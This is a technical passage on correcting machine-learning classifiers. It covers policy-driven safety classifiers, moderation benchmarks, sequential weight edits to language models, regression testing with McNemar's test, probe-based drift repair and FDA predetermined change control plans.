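Developers can measure how far a classifier overreaches by counting the harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype blocked too many. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real conversations.

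Much of this saving came from screening exchanges in stages. A linear probe checks every exchange, and it needs very little extra computation because it reuses Claude's internal activity. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stage that uses more computation and considers the question and answer together. False alarms from the probe do little harm, because they only trigger this closer look. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the system uses a fortieth of the computation of their baseline classifier for whole exchanges.

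A classifier trained from a policy can use little compute and rarely refuse harmless requests. But refusal rates and compute use don't measure how closely the classifier follows the constitution, or how reliably adding a sentence to the constitution changes the classifier's behaviour after retraining. If the language model that writes the examples applies a sentence wrongly, thousands of examples can contain the same mistake, much as a faulty labelling function mislabels a whole data set.

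### Reading the policy with every input

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights that anyone can download. The developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a classification. OpenAI first used the underlying approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded for agreeing with human experts. This method therefore also depends on labelled examples, but the model learns from them how to apply policies in general.

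OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests the models on several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model classifies the text correctly under every policy.

| Model | All policies judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion weights | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion weights | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
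| gpt-oss, 120 billion weights, without the extra training | 32.5% |

The 46.3% understates how accurately the model applies a single policy. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only about 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so we can't calculate the accuracy for a single policy. The comparison with the original gpt-oss model is more informative because it shows that training a model to follow policies helped considerably.

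Two public test sets of harmful and harmless texts give another view. OpenAI reports the results as F1, calculated from precision (the share of flagged texts that really break the policy) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The larger model's F1 was 82.9% on one set and 79.3% on the other. The smaller model matched it on the first and did slightly better on the second, so a developer may not need the larger model for simple policies.

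OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering such a classifier for complex risks. Having a model reason through a policy is also slow and takes a lot of computing. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. To save time, it runs small, fast classifiers first and has the reasoning model check only the texts they flag.

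Such a filter limits what a policy edit can do. Suppose the game forum adds a ban on selling accounts to its policy, but its filter sends the reasoning model only posts about cheating. The model would apply the new ban correctly to every post it received, but it would never receive the sales posts. The forum would also have to retrain or replace the filter.

The model's written reasoning can help a developer find the policy sentence that caused an error, but it isn't a reliable record. OpenAI warns that the reasoning may misstate the policy. A developer who suspects a particular sentence should change it and run the model on the same text again.

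### Writing a policy for a model

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and short examples near the boundary. It advises writers to avoid words such as "usually", state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. Early tests suggested the best length was 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, though the models could handle about 10,000 tokens. Adding more policies to the same prompt lowered accuracy slightly.

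A policy can contain bugs. The guide's sample spam policy allows content at level SP0 and prohibits it at levels SP2, SP3 and SP4. Another rule has the model lower the severity by one level if a case is unclear. An unclear advertisement at SP2 would therefore become SP1, which the policy doesn't define, so the model would have no rule for whether to allow it.

A close reader of the policy can find this gap and fix it, for instance by changing the instruction to "if a case is unclear, treat it as SP0". The model's answers might not reveal the gap, because they could all follow the same guess, as the sampled programs did in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*.

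### Instructions and examples compared on the same posts

Majumdar and colleagues tested whether models moderate better with a written policy or with past decisions. Their test set, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 Bluesky posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation system had flagged, similar posts it had not flagged, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

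In one condition, the models got the policy in up to three parts: short definitions of the labels, the reasons behind the rules, and detailed notes on scope and exceptions. In the other, they got the short definitions with ten past decisions for each of nine labels, plus ten safe posts. All the models could read images as well as text.

The best model on random posts was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the full policy, it had a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.60. With examples, its F1 was 0.59. Bluesky's own system had an F1 of 0.22 because it missed most violations.

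Only about 25 of the 1,000 random posts broke the policy, so these scores depend on very few posts. The scores of 0.60 and 0.59 are consistent with Gemini finding 16 of 24 violations in both conditions, with 13 false alarms under the policy and 14 with examples, a difference of one post.

The difference in cost and speed is much clearer. Examples multiplied the cost of running Gemini by 2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by 32. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, became 6.5 times slower, partly because the examples didn't fit into one prompt, so it had to process each post three times. Adding the full policy to the short definitions only slowed Gemma from about 61 to 49 posts a minute.

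The researchers got the best results with examples typical of each label. When they chose the past decisions most similar to the post being classified, the average false-alarm rate across ten models rose from 13.6% to 28.7%. One likely reason is that up to nine-tenths of the examples were violations, so a harmless post came with many similar posts that Bluesky had flagged. Some of those flags were also doubtful, since the researchers judged only 83.7% of Bluesky's flagged posts to be violations.

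Majumdar and colleagues put about a hundred examples in a prompt, so this comparison doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about classifiers trained on tens of thousands.

### Safety models that did not adapt to the policy

A model trained for moderation can apply a new policy less well than a general-purpose one. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own fixed list of harms. On random posts, its F1 was 0.14 with Meta's list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general-purpose model it was built from, reached 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Switching to Bluesky's policy changed Llama Guard's decisions, but the model still often missed insults that the policy defines as rude. Training on one set of definitions apparently made it harder for the model to apply another.

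Shieldstral, a 2026 safety model from Mistral, is meant to accept any policy, but it did no better. It found 96% of the violations among random posts but flagged 34% of all posts, for an F1 of 0.13. A general-purpose Mistral model reached 0.35. Size may explain part of the gap, since Shieldstral has 3 billion weights and the general-purpose model has 24 billion.

The setup may also have contributed, because the researchers asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one per label, and flagged the post if any answer was yes. If each question had a false-alarm rate of only 4% and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. A developer who adds a category to a policy used this way should therefore expect more false alarms, even if the model applies the new category accurately.

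### Stability or indifference

As Majumdar and colleagues added detail to the policy, most decisions about whether to flag a post stayed the same. Gemma 4 made the same decision at every level of detail on 95% of random posts, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 96%. The researchers take this as reassuring evidence of consistency.

The figure is weak evidence either way, because nearly all random posts are harmless. A model that ignored the policy and never flagged anything would be 100% consistent. The number of changes is better compared with the number of posts that were ever in question. Gemma's decisions changed on about 50 of the 1,000 posts (5%), and its precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 38 under the full policy. The added detail therefore affected a large share of the posts in question. The detailed notes also roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised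 F1 by up to 25%.

There is also some evidence that many rules don't affect a model's decisions. When the researchers asked the models to quote the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had flagged, Gemma never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and Qwen never cited 47.5%. But many of the rules concern matters such as copyright or fake accounts, which probably never came up in those posts. A model's stated reasons may also be wrong. To find out whether a model follows a rule, the developer has to change the rule and see whether the decisions it covers change accordingly.

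### One sentence revised after an error

Bluesky's definition of rudeness shows how such a revision might work. In shortened form, it is:

*A post is rude if it contains crude or disrespectful language without a constructive purpose.*

One post in ModerationBench contains the words "Performative horseshit". Gemma flagged it when it had only the short definitions and past decisions, although the human annotators considered it safe. The language is crude, so the definition does cover the post. The fault is in the policy, and a developer could correct it by adding a second sentence:

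*Crude language about a situation, an object or an experience, and not about a person or group, is not rude.*

The detailed notes in the full policy contain a similar exception, and Gemma did classify the post as safe when given the full policy. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the exception may not be the only cause. To test the new sentence on its own, the developer could run the model with and without it on a few posts with known answers.

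| Test post | Right answer before | Right answer after | Why include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Performative horseshit" | Rude | Not rude | It is the original error |
| "This queue is a bloody disgrace" | Rude | Not rude | The correction should extend to similar posts |
| "You are a pathetic liar" | Rude | Rude | The exception should not cover personal attacks |
| "Thanks, that helped" | Not rude | Not rude | The edit should have no effect here |
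| "This government is horseshit" | Rude | Unclear | A government could be a group or an object |

The last post reveals a new gap, and models disagree about such cases. In ModerationBench, one post called for destroying a government, saying "Kill it with fire!" Gemma considered this safe because it was about a government rather than individuals, while Qwen classified it as a threat against a group.

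People may also disagree about the right label. When Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe, two annotators agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. A better model can't settle such cases, so whoever owns the policy has to decide whether a government counts as a group and write the answer into the policy.

### Testing whether a model follows an edit

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, ran this kind of test on a small model that checks the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails. Jev-Guard has about 2 billion weights. It first selects the relevant policy from a tree of 73 and then judges the action under that policy. It answers without writing out any reasoning, so a complete review takes about a quarter of a second.

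One of the test policies allows employees to send public announcements to people at the company or at partner firms. The edited version allows only recipients at the company. The verdict on an email to a partner should change from compliant to violation, while an email to a colleague should remain compliant. Hu and colleagues wrote 30 cases where the edit should change the verdict and 30 where it should not, covering five kinds of rule. They edited only the policies, not the model's weights.

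Jev-Guard produces two separate outputs, and they failed in opposite ways.

| Output | Right before and after the edit, cases that should change | Right before and after the edit, cases that should not change |
|---|---|---|
| "Compliant" or "violation" | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| "Safe" or "unsafe" | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Both outputs were right on 45 of the 60 cases. A developer who tested only the cases that should change would prefer the safety output, and one who tested only the 30 that should stay the same would prefer the compliance output. A model that ignored every edit could get all 30 of those right.

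The compliance output changed correctly after all the edits about recipients, publication and storage location, and after half of those about permission for security work. It did not change correctly after any of the edits about how long an organisation may keep data. The original policy allowed up to 90 days and the edited one up to 30, so a request to keep data for 90 days should have become a violation, but the output remained "compliant" in all six cases.

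The safety output got those six right, but it called a request to keep data for 14 days unsafe under both policies. Under the 90-day limit, it accepted 90 days but rejected 14, which a model that compared the numbers would not do. The model may instead be calling a request safe only if its number also appears in the policy. That rule would produce all four observed answers. A request for 60 days under the 90-day limit would help to test this, since it is allowed but its number doesn't appear in the policy.

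Hu and colleagues also edited the categories. They split "credential access" into separate categories for password files and access tokens, then tested the model on 24 actions. It got 20 right, or 83%, but failed on all four that required the new distinction. It classified reading a password file as harmless. Reversing the order of the categories, which shouldn't matter, lowered accuracy from 96% to 75%.

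Giving the model only the relevant policy didn't clearly help. With all 73 policies in one prompt, the model was 79% accurate on 86 cases, compared with 66% when it selected a single policy first. However, reviews with all 73 policies took 3.5 times as long, and the model chose categories that didn't belong to the task in 115 of 128 cases, compared with 12 when it selected a single policy.

The test is small, and Hu and colleagues wrote the cases themselves. A larger model that reasons before answering might follow edits better. Even so, the results are a good reason to test each edit on cases whose labels should change as well as cases whose labels should stay the same.

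### Editing precedents instead of sentences

Some distinctions are hard to put into a sentence, even when moderators agree on individual cases. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, propose a system called CaseLaw, in which moderators edit a library of past decisions. One frozen model extracts the main claim and the most telling phrases from each post, and another turns them into a list of numbers, so that similar posts get similar lists. CaseLaw then classifies a new post in four steps:

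1. Find the 16 most similar cases in the library.
2. Discard any case whose similarity to the post is below that case's own threshold.
3. Let each remaining case cast one vote for its label, and choose the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, choose the label whose cases are more similar on average.
4. If no case meets its threshold, send the post to a person.

Researchers at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, tested CaseLaw on posts about hostility between men and women. The revised policy in their test makes exceptions, such as for people who are only expressing sadness about a relationship. As a simplified example, suppose someone writes about missing a former partner, and CaseLaw finds five similar cases.

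| Case | Similarity | Threshold | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.85 | Medium risk | Low risk |
| B | 0.88 | 0.80 | Medium risk | Low risk |
| C | 0.86 | 0.90 | High risk | High risk |
| D | 0.84 | 0.80 | Low risk | Low risk |
| E | 0.82 | 0.80 | Medium risk | Medium risk |

Case C doesn't meet its threshold. Under the old labels, "medium risk" wins by three votes to one. After moderators relabel A and B, "low risk" wins by three to one. If they overlook A, the vote is tied at two to two, and the post keeps its old label because the average similarity is 0.865 for "medium risk" and 0.86 for "low risk". The correction therefore depends on finding the affected cases. Moderators search for them with keywords and with examples of posts that the new exception covers.

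Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts with four risk levels. The new exceptions changed the labels of 10,000 of them. The table gives the average recall over the four levels.

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model that reads the policy | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that also gets similar cases | 78.6% | 66.1% |
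| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

CaseLaw's recall hardly fell, but the drop in the other methods may exaggerate CaseLaw's advantage. If the fine-tuned model had kept giving its old answers, it would still have been right on about 0.8 × 76.6%, or 61%, of the posts, plus a few of the changed ones by luck. Its actual 65.6% is close to that. Lu and colleagues don't make clear whether the other methods received the new exceptions, but these figures suggest those methods made little use of them.

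The results are easier to interpret under the original policy, where the model fine-tuned on 40,000 labelled posts did far better than the model that only read the policy. This fits OpenAI's statement about trained classifiers and suggests that the close result on ModerationBench may not extend to subjects where violations are subtle.

The library has to be large and well balanced. With 1,000 cases instead of 40,000, CaseLaw's average F1 fell from 83.8% to 64.0%. With 40,000 cases but the most common label appearing eight times as often as the rarest, F1 was 69.3%. Near-duplicates are also harmful, because several copies of one mistaken decision can outweigh the correct ones.

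Maintaining such a library also takes more work than editing a policy. If the exceptions affected the same share of the library as of the whole data set, moderators would have had to relabel about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases, whereas the exceptions take only four short paragraphs to write. Moderators can inspect the cases behind any decision, but no sentence in the library states the exception, so a moderator who wanted to know whether it also covers sadness about a friendship would have to try some examples and see how the library labels them.

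## Testing an edit and keeping it in force

Hu and colleagues tested Jev-Guard on cases that a policy edit should change and on cases it should leave alone. The same division works for every kind of correction, from adding training photographs to rewriting a weight matrix. The developer should decide which inputs belong in each group before making the change, because afterwards it is tempting to group them to match what the classifier now does.

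### Writing down the scope

Suppose a developer wants to stop the cow classifier from treating sand as evidence of a camel. The scope might read: "An animal on sand should get the class it would get on a plain background. Answers for photographs without sand should stay the same." The developer can derive four sets of test photographs from this scope.

| Test set | Example | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|
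| Known failures | The beach cows that prompted the edit | "Camel" becomes "cow" |
| Unseen cases that the rule covers | Cows on darker sand, or on another beach | "Camel" becomes "cow" |
| Similar cases that it should not change | Camels on sand, cows on snow | The answer stays the same |
| Ordinary inputs | A random sample of what users submit | Right answers stay right |

A network can learn to classify the known failures correctly by memorising them, so the unseen cases have to differ from the ones used for the edit, as they did in the wooden-wheel tests by Santurkar and colleagues. Photographs that the developer used to choose a layer or a penalty don't count as unseen.

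The scope should also state where accuracy should fall. For example, once a network ignores the patches in images of skin lesions, its accuracy on patched lesions should drop. A developer who doesn't expect this drop may undo a good correction.

After release, the developer reruns all four sets as regression tests with each later change, much as Compton and Jansen rechecked the stored cases in ripple-down rules. The sets need some upkeep because a policy change can make an old answer wrong, and a developer who keeps adjusting edits until the same photographs pass will eventually overfit to them. Replacing part of the ordinary sample now and then helps with both problems.

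When a correction involves retraining, the developer should also compare several networks retrained with the correction to several retrained without it. A network retrained with a new random seed will differ from the old one even if the correction does nothing.

### Thirty answers broken and twelve repaired

Suppose an edit corrects 40 of 100 target failures. On 10,000 ordinary inputs, it breaks 30 answers that were right and fixes 12 that were wrong. The net loss of 18 correct answers lowers accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, which is within the 0.25-point tolerance that Santurkar and colleagues used.

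McNemar's test checks whether such a fall could be chance. It ignores the 9,958 inputs that were right both times or wrong both times. If the edit were equally likely to break and to repair an answer, the other 42 inputs should split roughly evenly. With *b* broken and *c* repaired, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 324/42 ≈ 7.7

An imbalance at least this large would arise by chance with probability about 0.0055. An exact calculation, which is better for small counts, gives 0.008. So the fall is probably real, even though it is within the tolerance.

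A developer who compared the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would miss the fall. At an accuracy of around 95%, the standard error of the difference would be 0.31 points, which is larger than the fall. Comparing results on the same inputs before and after the edit reduces the standard error to 0.065 points. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is then 0.05 to 0.31 points, so the developer also can't be sure that the true fall is under 0.25 points. With 40,000 inputs and the same proportions, the upper end would be 0.24 points.

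The developer should also read the 30 broken cases. If they are scattered across classes, the edit may be acceptable. If they all belong to one class with 50 test images, that class has lost 60 points of accuracy. McNemar's test can't distinguish these situations. It would also give a statistic of zero to an edit that broke 300 answers and repaired 300.

Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on how common the target failures are. If they make up 1% of real inputs, the edit corrects about 40 errors in every 10,000 inputs and adds about 18 elsewhere. If they make up 0.2%, the edit corrects 8 and still adds about 18. It could still be worth making if the target failures are much more harmful than the errors it adds, as a missed cancer is more harmful than an unnecessary biopsy.

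A small test set can leave it uncertain whether an edit is harmful or safe. After the snow edit, the classifier got three fewer of 246 images right. Even if the edit caused three new errors and fixed none, an imbalance that large would arise by chance one time in four.

### Why one change affects others

Sculley, Holt and colleagues explained in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) why isolated improvements are so difficult. Drawing on experience at Google, they argued that a learned model mixes its inputs, so adding, removing or altering one feature can change how much the model relies on all the others. They called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and said it also applies to sampling methods, training settings and nearly every other choice a developer makes. In a later example, using GroupDRO on UrbanCars to correct the background rule strengthened the object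 rule.

An edit can also affect other programs that use the classifier's output. Suppose a farm's software estimates the size of a herd from the cow classifier's count. The classifier finds only 80 of every 100 cows, so the software multiplies the count by 1.25. If an edit lets the classifier find 95, the software will report 119 cows instead of 100, so improving the classifier will have made the estimate worse. Sculley and colleagues warn that the developer may not know that such software exists, and they recommend controlling who can use a model's output.

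They are also wary of training a second model to correct the first. The correction depends on the first model's errors, so improving the first model can make the whole system worse. Stacking several corrections can lead to a deadlock in which improving any one component harms the overall result. They suggest either teaching the first model the correction directly or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

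Taken literally, the slogan is too broad. A new exception in a ripple-down tree affects only the cases that reach it, and an overlay rule changes only the answers it is written for. A developer can tell which cases these corrections could affect by reading them, but has to measure the effects of retraining and weight edits. Sculley and colleagues recommend measuring them separately for different slices of the data.

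### When edits accumulate

An edit that passes every test on its own may still do damage when combined with many others. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) used ROME to replace facts in the language model GPT-J one after another, using four random sets of 1,000 facts. New edits almost always succeeded until a breaking point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the run.

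Before the breaking point, the model gradually lost earlier edits, changed its answers about related facts and got worse at ordinary tasks such as judging sentiment. Then a single edit disabled it, erasing nearly all the earlier edits and leaving it unable to do the ordinary tasks. Disabling edits like this one moved the layer's weights, on average, about 400 times as far as normal edits did, so a developer could catch one by checking the size of each change before saving it.

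Newer methods last longer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain the difference by how each method treats earlier edits. Consider a layer with a single weight, and let the original training data count for 9 in the matrix *C* and each edit for 1. In a bad case, every edit pushes the weight in the same direction, with an error of 1 to correct. After 100 edits, the weight has moved as follows:

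- If each edit ignores the earlier ones, it moves the weight by 1/(9 + 1), for a total of 10.
- If each edit protects the earlier ones along with the original data, edit number *t* moves the weight by 1/(9 + *t*), for a total of about 2.4.
- If the method always produces the weight that would result from making all the edits at once, the total is 100/(9 + 100), or about 0.92.

The total grows in proportion to the number of edits in the first case, grows with the logarithm of that number in the second, and never exceeds 1 in the third. Liu and colleagues prove that the worst case follows the same pattern in full-sized layers. They also derive an update that takes edits one at a time and gives the same result as making them all at once. The results match exactly only if edits to one layer don't change the method's target for the next.

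On a Llama model with eight billion weights, two standard editors failed after about 2,000 of 10,000 edits. With the new update, a Qwen model of similar size still gave the edited answer for 91.3% of the facts after all 10,000 edits. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. But it kept its original answer on just 8.8% of the prompts that the edits were not supposed to affect, and on only 11.3% of them after the first 1,000 edits. A developer who checked only the edited facts and general ability would have missed this, so the test sets also need similar cases outside the edit's scope.

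Other recent studies trace the collapse to uncontrolled changes in the weights. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits distort the directions in the weight matrices that matter most for general ability. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest-lasting editors all rescale their updates using running statistics, and collapse immediately without this step. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, older editors reduced scores on language tasks to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits, while the proposed method had not collapsed after 20,877.

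All these experiments changed facts in language models, and a developer may never make thousands of edits to an image classifier. But small losses can add up much sooner. Twenty edits that each lose 0.25 points would lose 5 points in total, even if each one passed its own test. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version. It also makes sense to keep the original weights and every exemplar so the developer can recompute all the edits together.

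### What survives retraining

The developer will eventually replace the classifier or train it on new data. Whether a correction survives depends on where the developer stored it.

| Correction | After retraining from scratch | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New labels, examples or example weights | Still applies if they remain in the training data | The data and weights |
| Penalties and constraints | Still apply if they remain in the training procedure | The masks, formulas or directions |
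| Redrawn curves and adjusted word weights | Must be reapplied | Each edit and the reason for it |
| Overlay rules | Still apply, but may not suit the new model | The rules and their test cases |
| Switched-off internal features | Must be found and switched off again | Examples that reveal each feature |
| Weight edits | Must be recomputed | The exemplars |
| Written policies | The text still applies, but a new model may interpret it differently | The policy and its test cases |

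Ripple-down rules aren't in the table because experts extend them without retraining. The regression tests must check that the other corrections still work after retraining, even those that carry over automatically, because a new random seed can lead to a different rule.

Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so edits to those weights can survive it, but the share that does varies widely. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested this in 254 configurations of language models, editing methods and fine-tuning methods. After 1,000 edits to GPT-J with one method, fine-tuning all the weights on unrelated questions lowered the edits' success rate only from 99.1% to 98.7%. In the worst case they highlight, Llama 2 with another editing method, the rate fell from 93.2% to 50.5%.

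When fine-tuning erased an edit, the model sometimes gave a new answer instead of returning to its old one. One edit had changed a person's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". A regression test should therefore check for the right answer, because a test that checked only that the old error was gone would have missed this failure.

Cheng and colleagues also count how many successful edits failed after fine-tuning, because new successes could hide these failures in the overall rate. This is good practice, but some of their counts don't fit their success rates. For 10,000 edits to GPT-J, they report that 22.4% of the successful edits later failed, while the overall rate fell by only 4.8 points. Since 99.1% of the edits had succeeded at first, new successes could have offset less than one point of the loss. The two figures presumably use different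 criteria for success.

Freezing the edited layers does not reliably protect the edits during fine-tuning. In one test with 1,000 edits, the success rate was 90.6% after fine-tuning every layer but 60.3% after fine-tuning only the layers without edits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each one. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) concludes instead that freezing the edited layer and training distant layers helps preserve edits. Until someone resolves this disagreement, the safest course is to rerun the tests after fine-tuning and reapply any edits that fail.

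### Estimating which answers break the policy

Regression tests cover only the cases that someone has collected. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a method, RCV, to look for errors that a classifier makes in daily use. RCV applies to safety classifiers that label each exchange with a language model as safe or unsafe. Such a classifier learned someone else's policy in training, so its labels may not match the policy of the company that uses it.

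RCV adds two small linear probes to the classifier and leaves its weights unchanged:

1. The classifier labels an exchange.
2. If the label is "safe", one probe reads the classifier's internal activity and estimates the probability that the label is right under the company's policy. If the label is "unsafe", the other probe does this.
3. If the probability is below 0.5, RCV reverses the label.

The two probes can give different weights to the same internal features. This is useful because a wrong "safe" label misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" label blocks something harmless. In all 60 comparisons, separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a single shared probe did. The average gain was 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the classifier and data.

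Sandoval and Topcu trained the probes on exchanges that the language model GPT-5-Nano had judged under a written policy. They tested RCV on three classifiers and two data sets, and compared the final labels with human labels that the probes had never used.

| Classifier and data | Agreement with the judge | Missed violations caught | Harmless exchanges blocked | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
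| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
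| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

Agreement with the judge rose in all six cases, but agreement with human labels fell in two. On WildGuardMix, the judge agreed with the human labels only 93.0% of the time, while WildGuard already agreed with them 98.7% of the time, partly because it had trained on some of this data. As a result, WildGuard learned some of the judge's mistakes from the probes. A company should check its judge against human labels before using it to correct a classifier.

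RCV can also add a rule that the classifier never learned. The test policy treated an assistant's promise to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, two of the classifiers caught about 12 points fewer of these violations than of the kinds they had trained on. With RCV, the gap shrank to less than 2 points. Besides editing the policy's text, the company needs exchanges labelled under the new policy, and the probes for this data set used about 13,000. It also needs access to the classifier's internal activity, because probes that used only the classifier's score caught 10 to 48 points fewer of the missed violations.

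### Detecting and repairing drift

RCV can also use the probes' estimates to detect changes in the inputs. It counts how often the estimated probability that a label is right is low, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and raises an alarm if low estimates stay more common than before. Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding a kind of harmful exchange that the probes had not trained on, until it made up 30% of the inputs. They ran the test for ten kinds of harm, with ten random seeds for each.

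RCV raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new kind had reached 11.5% of inputs and about 420 such exchanges had gone through the classifier. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without a change. A simpler monitor that compared the classifier's scores over time also detected all 100 changes, slightly later but with no false alarms, so RCV's advantage is more in what it can do after detecting a change than in detection itself.

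After an alarm, the company labels 300 recent exchanges and refits the probes. It then tests the new probes on another 300 labelled exchanges. They pass if the share of violations caught and the share of harmless exchanges blocked are each no more than 5 points worse than before the change. If they fail, the company can label more exchanges, up to 1,200, before it has to fine-tune the classifier. By this standard, RCV repaired 79 of the 100 cases, usually with 600 labels in total.

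"Repaired" means only that the new probes passed the check. In 35 of the 79 cases, they caught no more violations than the old ones. The check is also imprecise. In the one case where Sandoval and Topcu went on to fine-tuning, the 300 exchanges included only 47 violations, so each violation counted for 2.1 points and the standard error was about 6 points, more than the tolerance. Without fine-tuning, the refitted probes failed on those 300 exchanges but passed on a larger set of 2,820, so the classifier may not have needed fine-tuning.

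Sandoval and Topcu counted broken and repaired answers on 1,290 other exchanges after that fine-tuning. Each of five training runs broke between 4 and 8 answers and repaired between 3 and 8. The largest net loss was four answers, which would not be statistically significant under McNemar's test.

Repeated repairs have the same weakness as repeated edits. After each repair, RCV treats the new mix of inputs as normal and the new performance as the standard, so performance could in principle fall by almost 5 points with each of four successive repairs. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several kinds of harm in turn, two of the five sequences ended because the next kind raised no alarm. In one of them, more than half of the inputs that RCV treated as normal were already harmful material of the earlier kinds. Keeping the original standard alongside the latest one, and labelling a few exchanges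 even when there is no alarm, would reduce this risk.

### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

In medicine, regulators may have to approve a correction before anyone can use it. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance, when it reviews the device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

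The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, including whether they will happen automatically and whether every device will get them
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together

A plan for a skin-lesion classifier might allow retraining on photographs from a new camera. The protocol could require the new version to find at least as many cancers as the old one on a fixed test set, with results reported separately for different skin tones. If a version met the criteria, the manufacturer could release it without another submission, but the plan would not authorise the release of a version that failed. The plan would also not cover using the classifier for a different disease.

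A plan works best for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. If doctors discovered after approval that the classifier treated coloured patches as a sign of a benign lesion, the manufacturer could use the plan only if it already covered that kind of correction. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to decide whether the correction needed a new review, even if it was a single rank-one edit.
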